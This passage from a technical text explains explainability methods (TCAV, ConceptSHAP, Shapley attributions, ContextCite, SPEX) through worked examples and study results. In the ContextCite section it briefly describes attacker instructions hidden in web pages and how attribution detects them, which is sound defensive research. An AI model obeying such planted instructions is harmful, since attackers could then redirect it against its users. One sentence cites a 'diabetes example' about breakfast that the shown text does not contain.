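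2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV). It has a length of 1.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra output would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along the CAV. This is the directional derivative.
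4. Count the zebra photographs with a positive derivative and divide by the number of zebra photographs. The result is the TCAV score.

If a is the list of activations for a picture x, h is the part of the network that turns a into the zebra output, and v is the CAV, the directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

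Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The random pictures cluster around (1, 1) and the striped ones around (4, 5), and both clusters are round and equally wide. The best boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two centres, which has the direction (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). These are the derivatives for three zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Directional derivative |
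|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |

Two of the three derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. If A's gradient were (100, 0), its derivative would be 60 instead of 0.6, but the score would still be 2/3.

### Testing the score against chance

A network layer usually has thousands of neurons, so a linear classifier can often find a boundary between two sets of pictures even if both are random. Any set of pictures produces a CAV, and many CAVs are meaningless. To filter these out, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept with no consistent effect. They halve the significance threshold because they are testing two hypotheses.

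A concept can pass this test even if its effect is very small. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.1/√500 = 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The test also accounts only for variation in the choice of random photographs. All 500 runs use the same striped pictures, and if most of these show fabric, every run will produce a CAV for striped fabric.

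### Relative CAVs

Stripes, dots and meshes are all textures, so their CAVs may point in similar directions and all get high scores for zebras. To tell them apart, the analyst can replace the random photographs with pictures of the competing concepts. A classifier that separates stripes from dots and meshes gives a relative CAV, which points towards stripes and away from the other textures. Many of the scores Kim and colleagues report come from relative CAVs.

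When a relative score compares two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, swapping the sets of pictures only reverses the CAV, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some derivatives are exactly zero. A score of 0.9 for brown hair means that moving from black hair towards brown would raise the output for 90% of the pictures tested, though hair colour might still make very little difference to the output.

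### Fire engines, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to Inception v3 and to GoogLeNet, an earlier network from Google. They collected the concepts from existing datasets and an image search engine, and none was among the classes the networks had learned to name. As expected, red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. At one layer of GoogLeNet, dots also got a high score for zebras, but this result failed the significance test.

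TCAV also revealed associations that the networks had learned from their training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the output for "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a concept for one racial group. For dumbbells, the concept "arms" was more important than the others tested, even though Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures for each concept. Earlier researchers had generated pictures to make a network respond strongly to "dumbbell" and found arms attached to the weights, an observation that TCAV confirmed quantitatively.

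The accuracy of the linear classifiers also suggests where a network represents each concept. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out pictures. Colours were easy to detect in every layer, while objects and people became easier in later layers. High accuracy shows only that the information is available at that layer, so the derivative is needed to find out whether the output responds to it.

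Researchers can also use a CAV to sort pictures by how closely their activations point in its direction. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. Sorting can reveal that a CAV represents something other than its label, in this case perhaps the suits in the example pictures of CEOs.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues altered a picture of random noise until the network classified it as a zebra with 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for stripes were distributed differently for this picture than for real zebras. Comparing the scores with their usual distribution might therefore help to detect such attacks, though the researchers caution that this may not be enough for a defence.

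### Photographs with captions

TCAV scores are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which concepts a network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test with an approximately known answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In three others, each caption had a fixed chance, up to 100%, of being replaced with a random word. They trained one network on each set.

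A network could learn to recognize the object, read the caption or do both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that depended on captions should do badly. They also made image CAVs from photographs of each class, and caption CAVs from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, even the one trained with captions that were always correct, and the TCAV scores for the image concept were also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. These results are encouraging, but they only compare trends in four networks, and the two concepts were much easier to separate than, for example, stripes and a zebra's outline.

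Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person maps for either the network with perfect captions or the one with entirely random captions. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

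People shown the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With about 300 answers, the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever the maps from one method led people to the right concept, the other method's maps did not.

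This is strong evidence that people can't use these maps to compare how much a caption and the object above it matter to the model. But the participants saw only saliency maps, so the study doesn't show how well people would interpret TCAV scores. The task also suits TCAV, because the analyst already knew the two candidate concepts and made a CAV for each. A saliency map might reveal an unexpected third concept, such as a watermark, that an analyst working from a list wouldn't test.

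### Diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they don't.

The results for level 1, the mildest form of the disease, differed from medical practice. The network's output for level 1 was sensitive to microaneurysms, as it should be, but also to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 patients as level 2, which suggests that it gave this sign too much weight. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the sign less weight for level 1.

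The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high score for the level 1 output means that adding more of the sign would raise that output. But the network wrongly gives these patients an even higher level 2 output, and the level 1 score doesn't show how strongly the sign raises each output. An analyst would have to compare the sizes of the derivatives, or correct the network and see whether the errors disappeared.

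### A sensitivity without a size

TCAV scores each concept separately instead of dividing a prediction among them. It has no base value, and the scores don't add up to a meaningful total. Stripes, hooves and grass could all have a score of 1 for zebras. Each score describes a whole class, although the directional derivatives used to calculate it are computed for single photographs.

Because TCAV keeps only the sign of each derivative, it can't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and another to grass, and the zebra output is 3 × stripes + 0.01 × grass. Both derivatives are positive for every photograph, so both concepts have a score of 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could use a measure that accounts for the derivative's size. In several experiments they rank concepts by their scores, which assumes that an influence found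 in more photographs is also more important.

Like the plain gradient, the derivative can fall to zero when an output levels off. TCAV would then not count a zebra photograph with more than enough stripes, even if the network recognized the zebra entirely by its stripes.

### Dividing accuracy among concepts with ConceptSHAP

In 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a network's accuracy over a whole dataset, rather than a single prediction, among concepts. Its value function measures how much of this accuracy we can recover from a given set of concepts.

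To calculate it, we first reduce each picture's activations to a few numbers, one for each concept in the set, which show how strongly the activations point in that concept's direction. We then train a small extra network to reconstruct the layer's activations from these numbers alone, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network. If S is the set of concepts, the value is

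v(S) = (accuracy with S − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

Yeh and colleagues call this value the "completeness" of the concepts, which is not the same as the completeness of an attribution.

Suppose a network that separates zebras from horses is 90% accurate, and guessing is 50% accurate. We have concepts for stripes and grass:

| Concepts | Accuracy | Value |
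|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Stripes | 80% | 0.75 |
| Grass | 70% | 0.50 |
| Both | 86% | 0.90 |

Stripes add 0.75 if they come first and 0.40 if they come after grass, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.575. Grass adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes after stripes, which averages to 0.325. The two values add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is accuracy that depends on something other than these concepts. A list of TCAV scores can't show that a concept is missing.

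However, the extra network can exploit correlations. If most zebras in the data stand on grass, it can learn to turn a high number for grass into activations typical of a zebra. Grass then gets credit for accuracy even if the original network hardly uses it. ConceptSHAP is therefore closer to conditional Shapley values, which credit features for the information they carry. TCAV instead tests the original network's response to a direction.

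### Random photographs and unstable scores

TCAV results depend on which random photographs the analyst draws. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measured the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws. They proved that, under mild conditions and for a fixed set of concept pictures, this variability falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many reduces it to about a tenth.

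They checked this with networks for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each size, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The variability of the CAVs fell roughly as predicted in all four settings, but the variability of the TCAV scores often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the scores, where b is the part that more random examples don't remove. These standard deviations follow from their curves for an image classifier, ResNet-50, and a classifier of film reviews based on the language model BERT:

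| Network and layer | N = 10 | N = 300 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The image classifier's scores are fairly stable. But for layer 4 of BERT, two analysts with 300 random examples each could easily get scores of 0.45 and 0.65 for the same concept and reach opposite conclusions about its effect.

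TCAV uses only the sign of each derivative, so a small error in the CAV can change the score when a derivative is near zero. In the two-neuron example, suppose photograph C has a gradient of (4, −3). Its derivative along the true CAV, (0.6, 0.8), is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If the estimated CAV is (0.61, 0.79), the derivative is 0.07 and the TCAV score is 2/3. If the estimate is (0.59, 0.81), the derivative is −0.07 and the score is 1/3. With errors ten times smaller, the derivatives would be 0.007 and −0.007, but the scores would still be 2/3 and 1/3.

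Adding more zebra photographs may not help either. All the derivatives use the same CAV, so those for photographs with similar gradients change sign together. Derivatives of exactly zero should be rare in a real network, and in principle the variance should fall once the CAV is precise enough. But a derivative close to zero causes the same problem until the error in the CAV is much smaller than the derivative.

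Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using as many random examples as possible for one CAV when the direction must be precise, for example to remove a bias from a network. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance of the average is 1/s of the variance of a single run, so a standard deviation of 0.15 would fall to 0.03 with 25 runs.

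### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with the advice to split the examples. They agree that the jump at zero causes the instability, but they propose to remove the jump instead of averaging over it. Standard TCAV counts each photograph as 0 or 1. α-TCAV counts it as

Φ(αS)

where S is the directional derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. A photograph with a derivative near zero now counts as about ½, and a small error in the CAV changes this only slightly. As α grows, the curve approaches the original jump.

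Splitting the examples has a cost that the variance doesn't show. Each run has fewer examples, so its CAV is noisier and more of the derivatives get the wrong sign. This pulls the average score towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues analyse the effect by treating a photograph's estimated derivative as an average of N independent normal values, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For example, suppose μ is a tenth of σ and we have 400 examples. Their formulas give these results for one photograph whose true derivative is positive:

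| Method | CAVs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TCAV | 1 from 400 examples | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Average of 25 runs | 25 from 16 examples each | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| α-TCAV, matched to the 25 runs | 1 from 400 examples | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 1 from 400 examples | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Averaging over 25 runs makes the score more stable but also makes a concept with a definite positive effect look almost neutral. The matched version of α-TCAV has the same average with less variation, and needs only one CAV. It uses α = √N/(σ√(s − 1)), where s is the number of runs it replaces. The calibrated version uses α = √N/σ, and its score is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the estimate and no prior information about the derivative.

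For a whole class, each photograph needs its own α, because the same error in the CAV affects some derivatives more than others. Schnoor and colleagues divide each derivative by its estimated standard error, apply Φ and average the results. For the matched version, they also divide by √(s − 1) before applying Φ. They recommend training a single CAV on all the examples, and using the calibrated version when the score should be readable as a probability.

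They tested this on bird photographs, using ten species, ten attributes and three versions of a network. They drew the examples 250 times at each sample size (40, 160 and 400). Standard TCAV was the most variable method and matched α-TCAV the least. The variance of the scores fell with more examples for every method, including standard TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/N. All the methods ranked the concepts in nearly the same order, so an analyst who needs only a ranking gains little from the smooth curve.

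The case against splitting seems convincing when the normal model holds and the analyst can estimate the error of the CAV well. Averaging several runs still makes sense for anyone who uses the standard score, but they should report the number of examples per run. Otherwise, a score of 0.66 from small runs could look like a weaker effect than a score of 0.98 from a large one, even though both describe the same photograph.

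Even the calibrated score doesn't measure the size of a concept's influence. With enough examples, we can be almost certain that a tiny derivative is positive, and the score will then be close to 1.

### When the CAV points in the wrong direction

A CAV can be stable and still not represent its concept. The linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets of pictures, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute this difference to "distractors", variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept.

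Suppose stripes raise only the first of two neurons, while brightness raises or lowers both neurons by the same amount. Subtracting the second neuron from the first detects stripes best, because it cancels out the brightness. The classifier's CAV is therefore close to (0.71, −0.71), even though stripes don't affect the second neuron. If the zebra output has a gradient of (1, 2), its derivative along the true direction of stripes, (1, 0), is 1. Along the classifier's CAV it is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that stripes lower the zebra output. Breakfast got a negative contribution in the diabetes example for the same reason.

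Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based CAV instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the average activation of the pictures with the concept minus the average activation of those without it. In the example, if striped pictures are on average no brighter or darker than the others, brightness cancels out and the CAV points along (1, 0).

They tested this with pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without an inserted timestamp. The change in activations between the two pictures gives the concept's true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the classifier's CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on three datasets. As expected, the classifier's CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

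To test TCAV, Pahde and colleagues used artificial pictures of birds from ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as the wings or the beak, and the other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part. They measured each score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier's CAVs fell short. Both kinds reached it for ResNet-18. This measure ignores the direction of the effect, so a score of 0 would count as perfect even though it means the defining part lowers the output.

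The choice of CAV matters even more when researchers use it to change a network. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset so that networks would learn to associate timestamps with cancer. They then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with a pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier. The share dropped much less in the other two networks, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

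Subtracting averages is also the fastest way to calculate a CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times, and found that it gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time on their tabular data. But they also found that the different methods produced very similar CAVs, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences that Pahde and colleagues measured. The studies used different networks, layers and scaling of the activations, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Either way, pattern-based CAVs seem the better default for TCAV, though Pahde and colleagues recommend a linear classifier for detecting whether a picture contains a concept.

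### Layers and entangled concepts

The analyst also has to choose a layer, and different layers can give contradictory results. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Explaining Explainability*, using ResNet-50 and a network trained on Elements, their dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes. In ResNet-50, moving a late layer's activations towards stripes raised the outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", but at earlier layers these outputs weren't sensitive to stripes. The linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, so an accurate CAV doesn't guarantee a consistent score across layers.

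To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues compared the score at each layer with the average score of random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side of this average and 0 if half fall on each side. If six of eight layers agree, the measure is 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Cases with a consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
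| Cases with a consistency of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Complete disagreement between layers is rare, but an analyst who tests only one has a fair chance of finding an effect that several others contradict. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing more than one layer. They also explain that the CAVs from two layers can't normally be equivalent, because the layers between them would have to turn a step along one CAV into the same step along the other for every picture, which a network with non-linear layers is very unlikely to do.

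Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on shapes in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on shapes in which only triangles could be red. For both networks, they tested the class "striped triangles", which isn't defined by colour. Only stripes and triangles had high scores across layers in the first network, but red also had a high score in the second.

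They attribute this to the CAV rather than the network. When only triangles are red, the CAV for red also points partly towards triangles, so its score includes the network's response to triangles. As evidence that the network doesn't use red, they report that it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. This shows that the network doesn't need a striped triangle to be red to recognize it, but doesn't rule out that red also raises the output a little. The network could reasonably have learned this, since anything red in the training pictures was a triangle.

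Analysts can look for such entanglement by measuring the angles between CAVs. In the shapes dataset, the CAVs for red and triangle became more similar as the two concepts occurred together more often. The CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, because a shape can't have two colours at once. A CAV for red therefore also means "not blue" and "not green".

A CAV can include a concept's position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to test a network trained to recognize striped triangles on the left side of a picture. The network's output was sensitive to stripes on the left, but often showed no significant sensitivity to stripes on the right. A position-specific CAV is useful if the analyst intends it, but misleading if the example pictures happen to have the concept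 in the same place.

These problems are harder to avoid in medicine than with stripes and triangles. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, using 70 pictures for each sign. When they used random skin pictures as the comparison set, the linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate (50% is chance). Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they instead used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Classifiers for irrelevant objects such as rulers reached 80% to 90%. An analyst could therefore get a better CAV for rulers than for the signs that matter to a doctor.

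## The words of a prompt: attribution for language models

When the input is text, the features are usually words or longer passages. There is no average word to use as a baseline, and a word's effect often depends on the words around it. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) studied attributions for FinBERT, a version of the language model BERT for financial text. FinBERT outputs the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative, and they subtracted the negative probability from the positive one to get a sentiment score between −1 and 1.

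One of their texts was "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", which scored 0.94. As a baseline, they chose "The company reported financial statement for this year", which scored −0.04, close to neutral. They divided the difference among three phrases with Baseline Shapley, which takes absent features from one chosen input. This requires scoring eight sentences, including mixtures such as "The company reported strong financial statement for this year". They also tried the text with "stable" instead of "strong", which scored 0.87:

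| Text | "strong" or "stable" | "earnings" | "for this quarter" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong earnings | +0.95 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Stable earnings | +0.57 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

"Earnings" contributes much more in the second text, although the word and its baseline are the same in both. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague on its own and sounds positive mainly when it describes earnings, so the two words share the credit.

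They also prove that Baseline Shapley meets several conditions that they consider important in finance. For example, if replacing the baseline word with the actual one never lowers the score, whatever the other words are, then the word's contribution can't be negative. This follows from the formula, which averages the changes in score caused by that replacement. But meeting this condition guarantees only that the contributions agree with the model, so if FinBERT had learned to treat "strong" as bad news, a negative contribution would be correct.

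### Units, absence and outputs

Anyone explaining a language model has to choose the size of the features. Most models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, but a feature can also be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Small features locate an effect more precisely, but there are more of them and they interact more. For example, if a model splits "unprofitable" into "un" and "profitable", neither token's contribution means much without the other.

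The next choice is what to put in place of an absent feature. Deleting it is simple, but can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when we delete "not" from "The results were not good". A placeholder token keeps the other words in their positions, but a model that rarely saw placeholders in training may produce unpredictable outputs. A neutral phrase, as in the FinBERT example, usually gives more natural text, but someone has to choose it.

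The third choice is which output to divide. For a classifier, this is usually the probability or the log-odds of one label. Chen and Guo asked another model, BART-Large-MNLI, to assign a company to one of six industries based on a one-sentence description:

| Description | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| A leading marketplace | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| A leading AI marketplace | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| A leading lending marketplace | 0.05 | 0.82 |
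| A leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the last description, "AI" contributes +0.55 to the probability of technology and −0.31 to that of finance, while "Lending" contributes −0.22 to technology and +0.48 to finance. A display that colours "AI" green or red must therefore show the label next to it.

Comparing a phrase's contributions to several labels can help locate an error. The same model gave a hedge fund a 64% probability of being in technology and only 14% of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed +0.50 to technology and −0.20 to finance, while "quantitative investment management" contributed only +0.11 to finance. Chen and Guo conclude that the model is fairly insensitive to some financial terms and may need further training on financial text.

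A model that writes its own answer has no fixed list of labels, so attribution methods usually keep the answer it gave and calculate how probable that answer would be with parts of the prompt removed. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.4. Most methods use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, because long answers have tiny probabilities. The contributions show which parts of the prompt made this answer more likely, but not what the model would have written without them.

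### "Not good"

Suppose a model gives these invented sentiment scores to a two-word review:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | +2 |
| Both | −1.5 |

"Not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 3.5 if it comes after "good", so its Shapley value is −1.85. "Good" raises the score by 2 if it comes first and lowers it by 1.3 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is +0.35.

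Neither value describes what happens in the phrase. The +0.35 suggests that "good" makes this review slightly more positive, but adding "good" after "not" makes it much more negative. The interaction between the words is −1.5 − (−0.2) − 2 + 0 = −3.3. This term captures the negation, and the Shapley values split it equally between the two words. An explanation that lists −0.2 for "not", +2 for "good" and −3.3 for the pair is longer but much easier to understand. Treating "not good" as one feature would also work, if we knew in advance which words belonged together.

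*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". The positive meaning comes from "never" and "fails" together, but methods that score single words gave each a positive contribution, which would look like a mistake to most readers.

### The risk section of an annual report

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for every word in a long document, but feasible for its sections, which are far fewer. Chen and Guo used this approach to explain how GPT-5.2, a large language model from OpenAI, rated the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports to US regulators. They asked the model for a score from 0 to 10 and treated all the text under each risk heading as one feature, with empty text as the baseline. They repeated the calculation 30 times because the model's answers vary.

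For the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, the average score was 10. Credit risks contributed 4.04, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risks 0.22. The two largest contributions kept their ranks in every run, while three headings with contributions of about 1 often changed places. Removing the headings with the largest contributions changed the score more than removing those with the smallest.

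Chen and Guo consider these results consistent with the collapse, but they attribute the collapse mainly to rising interest rates and withdrawn deposits, which belong under the second heading rather than the first. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also scored 10, so the score didn't distinguish a bank about to fail from one that wasn't. GPT-5.2 is newer than the collapse and may have recognized the bank. The contributions may still accurately describe how the model scored the text, but they are weak evidence about the risks themselves.

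Chen and Guo used the shoe company Crocs' 2020 report as the baseline for its 2021 report. Financial and accounting risks contributed +2.80 to the change, which fits the debt Crocs took on to buy another brand. Economic risks contributed −0.70, as pandemic disruption eased.

### Finding the few sentences that matter

A prompt may contain several articles with hundreds of sentences, and an answer often depends on only a few of them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce the number of model runs. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, calculates the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then converts the probabilities to log-odds and, like LIME, fits a linear model whose weights are the attributions.

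In one example, ContextCite used only 32 runs to explain an answer based on 98 sentences. It fits the weights with a lasso, which works well if few sentences matter. An ordinary regression wouldn't work, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit 32 results exactly. ContextCite draws all coalitions with equal probability, so its weights are closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values.

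Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the sentences with the highest weights and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With 32 runs, the method matched or outperformed attributions from attention weights, gradients, the similarity between sentence and answer, and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

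The citations that a chatbot adds to its answers are supposed to support its statements, while ContextCite looks for the text that led the model to make them. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high weight even though it doesn't support the answer. The same applies to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In tests of such attacks, the planted text had the highest weight more than 95% of the time.

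Other papers have adapted the approach. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of sparse linear model to single tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) tried to save time by running a smaller language model in place of the one being explained, but smaller models gave less faithful attributions.

### Interactions in long texts

A linear model can't represent how "not" changes the effect of "good", however many runs it is fitted to. Adding a term for every pair of words helps, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. SPEX, from Kang and colleagues, finds the important groups without testing every one.

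It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. A term changes its sign when an odd number of the group's words are present. For "not good", the terms are 0.075 for the empty group, 0.925 for "not", −0.175 for "good" and −0.825 for the pair. With both words present, only the two single-word terms change sign, so the score is

0.075 − 0.925 + 0.175 − 0.825 = −1.5

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. For film reviews, SPEX kept between about 80 and 370 terms on average, depending on the length. It finds them as follows:

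1. It replaces selected words with a placeholder and runs the model on many such texts. The selections have a structure that adds the unknown terms together in 256 bins. Since few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term.
2. It repeats the runs with the placeholders switched on or off for a chosen set of words. This reverses the sign of a term if its group contains an odd number of those words. After several such sets, the pattern of signs identifies the group. The sets come from an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers a message from a noisy signal, because the small terms in each bin disturb the pattern.
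3. It subtracts the terms it has found from all the bins, which may reveal others, and tries again.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 random selections of words. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. In the "not good" example, the best linear model has an R² of 0.57. The Shapley values have only 0.13, because they match the scores for neither word and both words exactly but miss the other two by 1.65 each. These are some of the averages for real texts:

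| Task | Input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a passage | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX did best in every row, though its lead was small for questions about a passage. The comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage because its values must add up to the prediction for the full text and aren't designed to predict the output for partial ones. The test also provides little evidence about small edits. For a 400-word review, nearly every random selection hides between 170 and 230 words, so the explanations are tested on predicting the model's output for texts that nobody would write.

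One test used a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative terms to many words in the problem's last sentence, an irrelevant remark about pulling the lever without stretching first. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

The main drawback of SPEX is the number of model runs it needs to explain one text, which ranged from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In two tasks, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from an important group were also important.

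Boosted trees learn such patterns well because each question in a tree builds on the one before it. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random selections of words, trains boosted trees to predict the results, and calculates the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms are enough. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n features, or 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words. SPEX used 35,328 runs for a text of that length.

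ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations of film reviews and image captions. It was only about three to five times faster, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, with inputs of up to 512 words, its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a lasso. If the interactions don't build on smaller ones, the trees learn them poorly and the explanation can be wrong. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of words.

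For a short text, exact Shapley values with a few interactions seem the best choice, since they need no assumptions about sparsity. For a long prompt, ContextCite is a sensible first step because it takes much less computation. ProxySPEX is worth the extra computation when the answer depends on combining several passages.

### Contributions inside the model

The features in these methods can also be parts of the model instead of words. Butler and colleagues also used 96 of a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, as features. They switched off random combinations of these heads to measure how much each one mattered for the model's accuracy, but this didn't show what each head did.

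Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace a single answer through internal features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often label, such as "Texas". The method replaces some of the model's layers with a substitute built from these features and fixes the attention weights at their values for the prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens, each equal to an activation times a weight. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph may show "Dallas" contributing to "Texas", and "Texas" to the answer "Austin". The sums are complete only because the graph includes error terms for what the substitute fails to reproduce, and the graph doesn't explain where those errors come from. Like the LRP maps for vision transformers, it also leaves the attention weights unexplained, so it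 can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Since the substitute may work differently from the original model, researchers check a graph by changing the features inside the original and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

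## Small functions that attributions describe wrongly

Suppose a model has a single feature x, which is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and we want to explain its prediction at x = 0.5. Compare these two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = −½ if x is below 0, and 1 − x otherwise

The models f and g both have an average output of 0 and return 0.5 at x = 0.5. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its contribution to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, so someone who sees only the contribution can't tell which way to move x to get a higher prediction.

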